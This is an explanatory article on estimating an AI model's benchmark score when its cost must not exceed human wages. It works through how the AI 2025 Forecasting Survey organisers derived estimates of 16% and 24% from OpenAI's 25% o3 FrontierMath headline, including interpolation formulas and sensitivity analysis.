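# Estimating an AI model's benchmark score from its cost when the developer has not published the figures

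## Why a published score can leave the real question unanswered

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare models, track progress over time and, with some care, compare models with people. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real open-source projects, which human annotators checked for faults before release (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). The model receives a project's code and a description of something wrong with it, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. It solves the problem if the patched code passes tests that the model never saw.

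The headline score is the score a developer announces, regardless of how much the developer spent to reach it. That is enough for many purposes, but some questions about AI progress are partly about money, such as whether a model could do a piece of work for what a person would charge. Answering them requires the cost-matched score, which is the score a model reaches when it may spend no more than people would cost for the same result. Developers often publish the headline score without the cost, so anyone who wants the cost-matched score has to estimate it.

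### How computation buys a higher score

Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. Companies that host models charge by the token, so inference cost, the cost of running a trained model on a task, is usually the number of tokens times the price per token. In 2024 one hosting company charged $0.90 per million tokens for Meta's Llama-3 70B, according to *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan. At that rate, a task that uses two million tokens costs $1.80. Long tasks with many steps cost more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) capped its runs at 50 million tokens and paid about $10 for the average run.

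Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples, write out a long chain of intermediate thought before they answer. A longer chain uses more tokens but tends to give a better answer. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3's performance kept improving when it had longer to think. Larger budgets also help agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools. In AISI's tests on cybersecurity tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget passed 10 million tokens. With a limit of five million, those tasks would have seemed beyond the models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that many evaluations still report performance at one restrictive budget, so a low score may reflect the set-up.

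A model has many scores on the same benchmark, one for each way of running it. These scores form a score-cost curve when plotted against the money spent per task. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects a model's results at different reasoning levels with a line, and these lines typically flatten as thinking time grows. People have a score-cost curve too, since more hours of paid work generally solve more problems.

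ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how far apart the points can lie. It gives twelve results for a single model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The testers varied the reasoning effort and the harness, the program that connects the model to the tasks. With the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it selected. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

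| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| very high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

"GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could thus mean anything from 17.5% to 99.9%. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with either harness, presumably because a model that thinks more wastes fewer moves. More computation usually raises the score, but a higher effort setting does not always cost more, so it is better to have the actual cost of a run than to guess it from the effort setting.

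### One attempt, many attempts and a vote

Developers can also spend more by running the model several times on each task, and the score then depends as much on how they count those runs as on how much they spend.

Pass@1 is the score when the model submits one answer per task. Testers often run the model several times and average the results to get a steadier estimate of pass@1. A model that solves a problem in three runs out of ten has a pass@1 of 30% on it.

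Pass@k is the score when a task counts as solved if any of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, its pass@5 on that problem is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real gains are smaller, because when one attempt at a task fails, the next tends to fail too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified for one attempt each from three different models, with an average pass@1 of 76.1% and a pass@3 of 84.4%. Independent attempts at that success rate would have given almost 99%, but the actual gain of about eight points is still a large difference on a leaderboard.

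Somebody, or some program, still has to know which of the k answers is right. OpenAI met this problem at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, where a specialised version of o1 could submit 50 solutions per problem, like the human contestants. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, when it was later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. The candidates had included good solutions all along, but the system could not reliably pick them out.

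A majority vote doesn't require an answer key, because the developer runs the model many times and submits its most common answer. OpenAI reports that on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, o3 with a Python interpreter had a pass@1 of 98.4%, and the consensus of eight runs was right every time. A vote of eight costs about eight times as much as one answer. Voting works better when the answer is a number than when it is a code patch, since two correct patches can be written differently.

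### The survey and its two conditions

The distinction between a headline score and a cost-matched score mattered in practice for the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* explains that the organisers wanted people to commit to forecasts in advance, at a time of much talk about whether progress was hitting a wall. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Among other things, respondents forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open.

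A forecast of "the best score" is of little use unless everyone knows which scores count. The prediction market Manifold ran matching questions, and *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gives the rules in full. They allowed tools, scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act and see results) and other ways of getting more out of a model, on two conditions. The system could not have a systematic unfair advantage over the people in the human baseline, such as internet access that they lacked. It also could not use more computation than one could buy with the wages of a person doing the same task to the same level.

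Both conditions depend on the human baseline, which measures how well people perform a benchmark's tasks, along with their time or pay. For OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of about two minutes. Some of the survey's benchmarks had weaker baselines or none. Binksmith and colleagues listed a human score of 100% for Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from professional competitions, but this meant that at least one team had solved each puzzle, which is closer to a pass@k for the whole field of competitors than to any one team's score. They had no human score for FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, only the judgement of four eminent mathematicians and coaches that the problems were exceptionally difficult.

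Because of the fairness condition, the organisers treated pass@k differently across benchmarks. They refused it on SWE-bench Verified because a working engineer cannot check a patch against the hidden tests. They refused it on FrontierMath because people generally judge mathematicians on a single answer, as Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* explains. They accepted it on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, where the human experts could also see their scores as they worked.

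### The 71.7% that did not count

OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, far above the best result when the survey opened, which was 55%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's score because they took it to be a pass@5, the best of five attempts, and accepted only pass@1.

They may have been wrong about that. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* says that every model had "5 tries to generate a candidate patch" and that a model which failed after five attempts had failed the task, which does sound like best of five. But OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* uses almost the same phrase about five tries and then explains that the testers averaged the pass rates of all the attempts that produced a patch of any kind, and marked the task as failed if none did. On this account, the extra tries guarded against empty output, and nobody used the hidden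 tests to pick the best attempt.

The numbers point the same way. OpenAI put o3 22.8 points above o1 on this benchmark, which, taken from 71.7%, leaves 48.9% for o1. The system card gives o1 48%, computed by averaging. Had one figure been a best of five and the other an average, they ought to lie several points apart. None of this is proof, since the system card does not cover the early version of o3 that OpenAI tested, but 71.7% was probably something close to an ordinary pass@1. Epoch AI, a research group that later analysed the survey with its organisers, listed 71.7% as the state of the art "after o3" without comment. (The benchmark itself has since stopped being informative: Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had the leading model at 97% in September 2026, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models.)

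The fairness condition also has a problem that OpenAI's footnotes cannot resolve. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) points out that human developers usually get feedback on a patch and revise it, while the model can submit only once. Ruling out pass@5 removes an advantage for the model, but human developers can still revise their work after feedback.

### Why the cost condition needs a cost

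An outsider can argue about fairness from a description of the method, but can't assess the cost condition without figures. Suppose an engineer who earns $100 an hour fixes a bug in 15 minutes, at a cost of $25. A model that costs $40 to run on the same bug fails the condition, however good its patch is. If the developer publishes the patch but not the cost, outsiders can't tell that the model failed.

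For a whole benchmark, "to the same level" means that the human cost depends on the score. Suppose a model scores 20% when it spends $10 per task and 30% when it spends $100, while people would cost $40 per task to reach 20% and $60 to reach 30%. The model's 20% counts because it costs less than people would, but its 30% doesn't because it costs more. The cost-matched score is the score at the crossing point, the spending level between $10 and $100 where the model's curve and the human curve give the same score. Finding it requires both curves, or at least enough points to sketch them.

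The cost-matched score can also be higher than the published one, when testers spend much less on the model than a person would cost. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that agents on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, spend at most a few dollars per run on work that might take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars. Recent models would probably do much better with the same budget as the person.

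Without costs, disputes about whether a score counts tend to make no progress. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath using OpenAI's own scaffold, and traders on Manifold argued at length about whether to accept the result. One objected that it was more than double Epoch AI's own measurement. Another replied that a system which thinks for longer, or makes many attempts and compares them, is still legitimate so long as it never sees the answers. That is a reasonable reply about whether the method is fair, but nobody in the exchange gave a cost.

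### Which figure is missing

What an estimator can do depends on what the developer left out.

Sometimes a model's score is public but the developer has withheld the cost. OpenAI announced that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, but the survey's organisers had to reconstruct both the cost of running the model and the mathematicians' pay. Their best guess at the cost-matched score was 24%, which Binksmith and colleagues marked as unconfirmed because the costs were uncertain.

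In other cases the number of tokens is public but the price is not. When o3 took the ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI had not yet put the model on sale. Outsiders knew how much computation it used, at least in relative terms. The stronger configuration used 172 times as much as the weaker one, according to a statement by ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. But they had no price with which to calculate the cost. The usual remedy is to use the published price of a similar model as a proxy, but similar models can be priced differently. Kapoor and colleagues give an example of two models with about the same number of active parameters (the internal values a model uses for each token) whose prices differed twofold on the same hosting service. They recommend that evaluators publish token counts alongside dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate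 the cost when prices change. Known token counts also make it easy to correct an estimate once the model has a price.

Sometimes nobody has measured the score at all. By May 2025 there was no public result for o3 on Cybench, and knowing the model's cost would not have provided one, so the evidence had to come from other tests. On OpenAI's internal set of professional security puzzles, o3 had scored 58% and o1 23%. In a US government evaluation, o1 had scored 45% on Cybench. Binksmith and colleagues concluded from these results that o3 would beat o1 on Cybench by a considerable margin, but they gave no figure.

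## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath: from a 25% headline to estimates of 16% and 24%

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, the last of twelve days of livestreamed launches. In Coconote's transcript of the event, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, Mark Chen, who led research at the company, calls FrontierMath the toughest mathematical benchmark then available. He says every available model scored below 2%, while o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". The chart on screen showed o3's result as a single bar in two shades of blue, with the dark part ending near 8% and the light part near 25%. Nobody explained what the light part stood for or mentioned what it had cost.

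This left the organisers of the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey unable to either accept or reject the score. Eric Neyman, a forecaster who was trading on Manifold's copy of the FrontierMath question, asked Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, how the question would resolve if nothing more was published by the end of the year. Neyman thought the main difficulty was that outsiders had no idea how much OpenAI had spent on the 25% and might never find out. He also asked how much spending would count as competitive with human wages, and whether $100,000 or $500,000 would qualify. His own "random guess" was 5–10%, the range that contained the dark bar.

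The organisers replied in the comments on Manifold that they would first ask Epoch AI and OpenAI for more information, and if none came in time they would settle on 16%, with low confidence. They later changed this to 24%. Traders were betting on ranges of scores, and Neyman's guess, the first estimate and the revised one each fell in a different range.

### Borrowing a cost from ARC-AGI

The organisers had no cost figure for the FrontierMath run, so they used one from ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle benchmark on which OpenAI had announced results at the same event. They chose it because a tweet by an Epoch AI employee suggested that OpenAI's spending on the two evaluations was of the same order of magnitude.

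For ARC-AGI they had two figures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a lighter configuration, which took 6 samples per task, and a heavier one, which took 1,024. The lighter one then came to about $20 per task, or $2,000 for 100 tasks. ARC Prize gave no dollar figure for the heavier one, only the 172-fold ratio. The presenter of *o3 - wow*, a video commentary from the same night, multiplied $2,000 by 172 and got about $350,000. The organisers used the same total, which makes $3,500 per task. (ARC Prize has since repriced both runs upwards.)

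They then guessed that the dark bar corresponded to something like the cheaper ARC-AGI configuration and the light bar to the more expensive one. FrontierMath problems are harder than ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, so they raised the upper cost from $3,500 to $10,000 per problem. They left the lower cost at $20 because they thought a dark bar often meant a single attempt, which would cost less than the cheaper ARC-AGI configuration. This gave two points for the model, 8% at $20 per problem and 25% at $10,000.

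The human estimates were not based on measurements. The organisers imagined the problems sorted by how much people would have to spend to solve them. They guessed that a problem at the 8th percentile of difficulty would take a graduate student about four hours, or $200, and one at the 25th percentile about three days, or $1,000. Someone who spends $200 on every problem should then solve only the easiest 8%, which gives an estimated human score of 8% at $200 per problem and, by the same reasoning, 25% at $1,000.

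At a score of 8%, the model cost a tenth as much as people, and at 25% it cost ten times as much. The costs are equal halfway between the two scores, at 16.5%, which the organisers gave as roughly 16%.

### Rereading the tweet

In the first version, the organisers assumed that the Epoch employee was comparing costs per problem. They later decided that the employee had probably meant total costs, which lowers the estimated cost per problem because FrontierMath had more problems than the ARC-AGI set had tasks. If OpenAI spent about $2,000 and $350,000 in total on roughly 300 problems, the model's costs were about $7 and $1,200 per problem.

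The organisers also dropped the allowance for harder problems, which was sensible because a total already includes any extra thinking those problems needed. They did not change the human costs. The model's points were now 8% for $7 and 25% for $1,200, and the crossing point rose to about 24%.

Neither change alone would have been enough. Dropping the allowance while still reading the tweet as a cost per problem gives 19%. Reinterpreting the tweet while keeping the allowance at the same proportion gives a little over 20%.

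The organisers did not say how many problems they divided by, but $7 and $1,200 per problem are consistent with about 300. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. However, thezvi's *o3 oh my* quotes an OpenAI researcher's thread that gives the 25% as a result on "FrontierMath 2024-11-26", an early version with 180 problems. If the same totals covered only 180 problems, the costs were about $11 and $1,940 per problem, and the estimate drops to just under 22%.

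### The formula for the crossing point

The calculation works for any benchmark with two scores and four costs. Call the model's costs at the low and high scores a_L and a_H, and the human costs h_L and h_H. Let t be the fraction of the way from the low score to the high one, so that t = 0 means 8% here and t = 1 means 25%. Under log-linear interpolation, the logarithm of the cost C rises in a straight line with t:

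model: ln C = ln a_L + t × ln(a_H/a_L)

people: ln C = ln h_L + t × ln(h_H/h_L)

At the crossing point the two costs are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and collecting the terms in t gives

t × [ln(a_H/a_L) − ln(h_H/h_L)] = ln(h_L/a_L)

and since the bracket is the same as ln(h_L/a_L) + ln(a_H/h_H),

t = ln(h_L/a_L) / [ln(h_L/a_L) + ln(a_H/h_H)]

cost-matched score = low score + t × (high score − low score)

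The ratio h_L/a_L is how many times cheaper the model is at the low score, and a_H/h_H is how many times more expensive it is at the high score. The crossing point is closer to the score with the smaller ratio. The formula applies only when the model is cheaper at the low score and more expensive at the high one. If the model is cheaper at both, the headline score counts in full. If it is more expensive at both, even the low score does not meet the cost condition.

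| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Model's cost at 8% | $20 | $7 |
| Model's cost at 25% | $10,000 | $1,200 |
| Human cost at 8% | $200 | $200 |
| Human cost at 25% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Model cheaper at 8% by a factor of | 10 | 28.6 |
| Model dearer at 25% by a factor of | 10 | 1.2 |
| t | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Cost-matched score | 16.5% | 24.1% |
| Cost per problem at the crossing point | $447 | $920 |

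In the revised version the light bar costs only 20% more than people would, so nearly all of the 25% survives.

We can also use the human figures to answer Neyman's question about money. At $1,000 per problem, people would need about $300,000 to score 25% on 300 problems. A run that reached 25% would therefore pass if it cost $100,000 but not if it cost $500,000.

### Straight lines through two points

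Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) gives a reason to distrust log-linear interpolation at low scores. Because a score must stay between 0% and 100%, it traces an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of cost over a wide enough range. The curve looks straight from about 20% to about 80%. Most of the gap between 8% and 25% lies below 20%, where the curve is still getting steeper. A straight line between two points there runs above the curve, so it gives an estimate that is too high.

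To check how much too high the straight-line estimates are, suppose that the model and the people both follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the logarithm of the odds of success rises linearly with the logarithm of cost. The fraction t and the cost at the crossing point stay the same, since t depends only on the four costs. Only the conversion from t to a score changes. The first version then gives 14.5% instead of 16.5%, and the revised version gives 23.7% instead of 24.1%. Ignoring the curvature causes some error when the crossing point is halfway between the known points and very little when it is close to one of them.

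The two bars may not belong on the same curve. If the light bar was a majority vote over a thousand runs, the last several hundred votes may have added almost nothing. o3 would then have come close to 25% at a fraction of the full cost, and the straight line would underestimate its score at that cost. If OpenAI gave the model a tool only for the light bar, the score may have jumped when the tool was added, and nobody outside the company could tell at what cost that happened.

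The human line is much steeper than the model's. By the organisers' figures, people get from 8% to 25% by spending five times as much, while o3 needs 500 times as much in the first version and about 170 times in the revised one. Forethought reproduces a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which people also improve faster than models as the time budget grows, though the chart covers machine-learning research tasks, not mathematics. The difference in slope is therefore plausible, but the figures of five and 170 both come from guesswork.

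### What people would be paid for

In the cost condition, "the same task to the same level", "task" could mean one problem or the whole set. The organisers gave every problem the same budget, which treats people and o3 alike, since OpenAI also paid for the problems that o3 failed. On a set of 100 problems, people would spend $100,000 to score 25%, including $75,000 on problems they never solved.

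Mathematicians who were free to choose would instead look through the set, recognise many of the problems as hopeless and spend their time on the others. Extending the organisers' human curve down to the easiest problem gives a total cost of about $9,600 for solving the easiest 25 problems in every hundred, provided that nobody spends anything on the other 75. Averaged over the whole set, this is $96 per problem, compared with the organisers' $1,000. The easiest eight cost about $1,100, or $11 per problem in the set.

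With those human costs and the revised model costs, t falls to 0.16 and the cost-matched score to just under 11%. This is an extreme case, because nobody can tell in advance exactly which problems will be solved. But some sorting is realistic, and it lowers the estimate from 24%. The interpretation of "the same task" can therefore affect the estimate more than the interpretation of the tweet does.

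The percentile method also has weaknesses. It assumes that a given budget solves every problem up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, but in practice some attempts at easy problems fail and some at harder ones succeed. It also bases every price on a graduate student's hours. Binksmith and colleagues say the problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. They also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought that, without a real expert in the area, the best hope was someone like a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software. A student from an unrelated field might make no progress in three days, so the $200 and $1,000 figures make sense only if each problem goes to a student who already knows the area.

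Models and people also find different problems hard, which complicates the comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts roughly 25% of FrontierMath at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level, so the organisers' 25th percentile falls at the top of the easiest tier. Yet *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported its smaller model o3-mini solving 28% of the hardest tier and 32% of the problems overall. If o3's successes were spread across the tiers in the same way, paying people to solve the same problems would have cost far more than $1,000 each. The organisers compared equal scores and let people earn theirs on the easiest problems, which is a reasonable reading of "the same level" but the less generous one for the model.

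### What the light bar was

All of this assumes that the 25% was eligible. The organisers were willing to accept a majority vote if it cost no more than people would, because people can also try several techniques before they answer. But they had ruled out pass@k on this benchmark, so if the light bar was a pass@k score, the 25% would be ineligible at any cost and only the dark bar would count.

Commentators at the time read the chart differently. The presenter of *o3 - wow* said that the dark part was one attempt and the light part the most common of many answers, but conceded that OpenAI had not said so. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* took the dark part to be six tries, from which o3 attempted to pick the best, and the light part to be "the best of 1000 attempts", without making clear whether the model chose the best one or it was identified using the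 answer key. In the livestream, an OpenAI researcher described the solid bars in a chart of o3-mini's results on a school mathematics competition as pass@1. If OpenAI used the same convention for FrontierMath, the dark part was a single attempt, as the organisers had guessed.

Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher scores in the light bar meant. He said they could reflect some combination of extreme computation, tools, scaffolding and majority voting.

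The best evidence comes from o3-mini. Glazer noted that OpenAI announced two very different FrontierMath scores for that model too, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. OpenAI did describe how it got the higher score, 32%. It prompted o3-mini to use a Python tool and counted problems solved "on the first attempt". The model had scored only 20% with eight tries. Glazer had seen the reasoning from the high-scoring run, which was extremely long, with the model catching its own mistakes and backtracking until it reached an answer it was confident in. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes it as plausible that o3 had similar help.

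This makes pass@k the least likely explanation, since OpenAI evidently got a jump of this size from single answers. But it also weakens the cost estimate, because the $1,200 comes from an ARC-AGI run with 1,024 samples per task. If o3 instead wrote one very long answer to each problem, with access to a tool, the light-bar result may have cost far less than $1,000 per problem. The full 25% would then count, and there would be no crossing point.

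The rules also allowed the organisers to adjust or reject a result if there was evidence that contamination, meaning training on the test problems, had substantially raised it. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50 of them. The OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes nevertheless listed FrontierMath among the test sets that were "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated". OpenAI's access alone is not evidence that it trained on the answers, and the organisers made no deduction for that access.

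### The case for Neyman's 5–10%

Neyman based his guess of 5–10% on the dark bar and gave no calculation. Under the organisers' method, even a very expensive light bar could not have justified it. With the other three costs from the first version, the crossing point falls below 10% only if the light bar cost more than $30 billion per problem. The guess needs other support, such as the light bar showing pass@k, or people being good at skipping hopeless problems.

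The wording of the rules also supports it. Earlier in the same exchange, the organisers had told Neyman that the question would resolve to the best reported score that counted. OpenAI had reported two scores, about 8% (the dark bar) and 25% (the light bar). The organisers' two estimates of the light bar's cost, $10,000 and $1,200, were both above the $1,000 that people would cost, so the 25% did not count. The best remaining score was about 8%. Nobody had reported 16% or 24%, which are estimates of what o3 would have scored at a budget that OpenAI may never have tried.

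Neyman's answer therefore fits the stated criteria better. But unless the light bar was ineligible, it is almost certainly too low as an estimate of what o3 could do for a human wage. It counts only what the model achieved for a few dollars per problem, whereas the budget for people would have been hundreds. The organisers preferred the estimate of 24% and entered it in the survey as the state of the art. Binksmith and colleagues observed that, by that measure, o3 had already passed earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

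## How errors in the cost figures change the estimated score

The organisers gave no range around their estimate of 24%, though all four costs behind it were guesses. The calculations below, which are not the organisers' own, vary the four costs in each version of the estimate to show how much the estimated score changes when a cost is wrong.

### When the model's price is wrong

Suppose o3 really cost k times what the organisers assumed, at both the low score and the high one. The formula for the crossing point was

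t = ln(h_L/a_L) / [ln(h_L/a_L) + ln(a_H/h_H)]

Multiplying a_L and a_H by k lowers the numerator by ln k. In the denominator the first term falls by ln k and the second rises by ln k, so the sum stays the same. Therefore

change in t = −ln k / [ln(h_L/a_L) + ln(a_H/h_H)]

The denominator, D, measures how much faster the model's cost grows than the human cost. In the revised version, the model's cost grows 34 times as much (171 divided by 5), so D is ln 34, or 3.53. In the first version, the factor is 100 and D is 4.61.

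The two scores are 17 points apart, so each tenfold rise in price lowers the estimated score by 17 × 2.30/3.53, or about 11 points, in the revised version and by 8.5 points in the first. Each doubling lowers it by 3.3 points in the revised version and 2.6 in the first.

| Model's costs multiplied by | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.1% | 25% (the full score) |
| 1 | 16.5% | 24.1% |
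| 1.3 | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| 30 | even 8% costs too much | even 8% costs too much |

A price that is 30% too low reduces the estimate only slightly, from 24% to 23%, but one that is ten times too low reduces it to 13%. Such errors do happen, as when ARC Prize later revised the prices of the runs from which the organisers took o3's costs.

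### Wages, and errors that cancel

An error in human wages has the opposite effect on t from the same error in the model's price. If people cost m times as much at both scores, t rises by (ln m)/D. The model's price and the wage affect t only through their ratio, so t does not change if the model's costs and the human costs are both wrong by the same factor. For example, an estimator who underrates the difficulty of the problems, and so halves the cost for both o3 and the students, still gets the right score.

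The organisers' figure of $200 for four hours works out to $50 an hour, which is low for people who can do research mathematics. METR (2026), in a study of agents that speed up the training of a small language model, valued skilled contributors' time at $150 an hour. At that rate the human costs triple, and o3's full 25% counts by a wide margin.

The estimates of how long people need can also be wrong. METR expects that the figures for its own benchmark tasks probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it timed had less context than professionals have in their daily work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that some of the figures are estimates because reliable timings were not available. If the organisers' four hours and three days were twice what a well-chosen student would need, the cost-matched score would be 20.8%.

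Errors in the human costs affect the estimated score less than the budget. Halving the human costs lowers the score by about a seventh, but it lowers the spending level at the crossing point from $920 per problem to about $340. METR also observes that rescaling the human costs for its own curves shifts the budget at which they cross relatively more than the performance there. When wage data are poor, the score is therefore more reliable than the dollar figure.

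### When only one cost is wrong

A mistake about the problem count changes both of o3's costs, but other mistakes change only one. For example, if the dark bar was a single attempt, only the $7 is too high. For small errors, the cost at the high score has a weight of t in the estimate, and the cost at the low score 1 − t. In the revised version, these weights are 0.95 and 0.05.

The cost of the dark bar therefore barely affects the estimate, which is 24.5% if that cost was $0.70 per problem and 22.5% if it was $70. A tenfold error in the cost of the light bar alone would lower the estimate to 17.8%. The best way to improve the 24% estimate is to check the $1,200 figure and the $1,000 human figure beside it.

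### The ceiling at the headline score

The same error in the other direction has much less effect. If o3 was 17% cheaper than the organisers thought, it cost no more than people at a score of 25%, so the headline score counts in full. If it was ten times cheaper, the estimate is still 25%.

With a tenfold price cut, the formula gives t = 1.6 and a score of 35%. OpenAI published no run of o3 above 25%, so there is no evidence for that score. The model might have reached 35% with more spending, or its score might have levelled off at 26%. An estimator can conclude only that the score at a human budget is at least 25%.

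Statisticians call an observation like this censored, because they know the value lies beyond some limit but not how far. Censoring is common in medical trials, where a patient may leave before the researchers have recorded all the costs of treatment. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*, describe two naive ways of handling such patients. One is to treat the recorded cost as the total, which underestimates costs. The other is to drop the incomplete records, which generally also biases the estimate because the complete ones often come from patients who died sooner. Both mistakes are possible with o3, as the next calculation shows.

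Under the survey's rules, only a reported score could count, so 25% was the most that o3 could be credited with. But 25% is only a lower bound on what o3 could have scored with a budget equal to a mathematician's pay.

### A factor of three either way

The exact uncertainty in the $1,200 and the $1,000 is unknown, but a factor of three seems a modest allowance, since the first figure is borrowed from another benchmark and the second is a wage bill that the organisers guessed. Suppose that each figure has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, so that the light bar probably cost between $400 and $3,600 and people would probably cost between $333 and $3,000. More precisely, suppose that the logarithm of each cost follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln 3, that the two errors are independent, and that the costs at 8% stay fixed.

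The full 25% counts whenever ln(a_H/h_H) is zero or less. The chance of this can be calculated without simulation, because the logarithm is normally distributed with a mean of ln 1.2, or 0.18, and a standard deviation of √2 × ln 3, or 1.55. It equals the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −0.18/1.55, which is 45%.

For any score s between 8% and 25%, the cost-matched score is below s when

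ln(a_H/h_H) > ln(h_L/a_L) × (25 − s)/(s − 8)

and this gives the rest of the distribution.

| Cost-matched score | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below 17% | 4% |
| 17% to 20% | 18% |
| 20% to 23% | 22% |
| 23% to just under 25% | 11% |
| The full 25% | 45% |

The 5th percentile is 17.4%. The median is 24.1%, the same as the organisers' estimate. The ceiling does not affect the median because fewer than half of the draws are censored.

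A single number describes this distribution badly. Nearly all the values above the median of 24% are exactly 25%, while those below it trail off towards 17%. Only about one draw in nine falls in the two points just below the 25% ceiling. Counting the censored draws as exactly 25% gives a mean of 22.7%, and dropping them gives 20.7%. The median, the mean and the most likely value all differ, and none of them shows the nearly even chance that OpenAI's headline score met the cost condition as it stood.

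It is better to report that chance along with a low percentile: "45% that the full score counts, 5% that the answer is below about 17%". The first version of the estimate, treated the same way, gives only a 7% chance that the full score counts. Rereading the tweet therefore added eight points to the estimate and made it almost as likely as not that the headline score met the cost condition.

Health economists report their results in a similar form. Whether a new treatment is worth its extra cost depends on how much a health service will pay. *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* show the share of simulated draws in which the treatment is worth it at each level of payment. *Economic evaluation of the NET intervention versus guideline dissemination* explains these curves in a study of care for mild head injuries. For o3, the mathematician's wage takes the place of the payment level. The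 chance that the full 25% counts is 29% at $25 an hour, 45% at $50, 63% at $100 and 72% at $150. Readers who disagree with the organisers about wages can look up the chance at the wage they think is right.

### How much depends on the factor of three

The factor of three is a guess, but the 45% chance that the full score counts does not depend on it much, because the organisers' central figures were so close to a tie. The chance is 43% with a factor of two and 47% with a factor of five. The 5th percentile of the estimated score is proportionally more sensitive, falling from 19% with a factor of two to 16% with a factor of five.

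About 7% of the simulation's draws are impossible because people need less money to score 25% than to score 8%. Without those draws, the chance that the full score counts rises to 49% and the 5th percentile rises to about 18%.

Holding the costs at 8% fixed has a larger effect, and it makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. Much of the doubt about o3's costs was about things that would shift both figures together, such as the price of computation or the number of problems to divide the total by. If the factor-of-three errors apply to all the model's costs and all the human costs, the chance that 25% counts is still 45%, but the 5th percentile falls to about 12%. There is also a 1% to 2% chance that o3's 8% cost more than people would have charged.

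### Curves that are nearly parallel

All these ranges would be much wider if o3's cost had not risen so much faster than the human cost. The formula divides by D, which approaches zero as the two curves become parallel, so any error in the price would then move the crossing point very far.

If the dark bar had cost $120 per problem instead of $7, with the other three costs as in the revised version, the model's cost would rise tenfold between the two scores while the human cost rose fivefold. The two costs would cross at a score of 20.5%. If the model's price were a sixth lower, the full 25% would count, and if it were two-thirds higher, even the 8% would cost too much. An ordinary error in the price could therefore put the estimated score anywhere from 8% to 25%.

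If the curves are parallel, they never cross. If the human cost rises faster than the model's, they may still cross, but the model is then cheaper above the crossing. METR notes that its method assumes returns diminish faster for spending on agents than for spending on people. It thinks this assumption describes current agents well but expects it to stop being true at some point.

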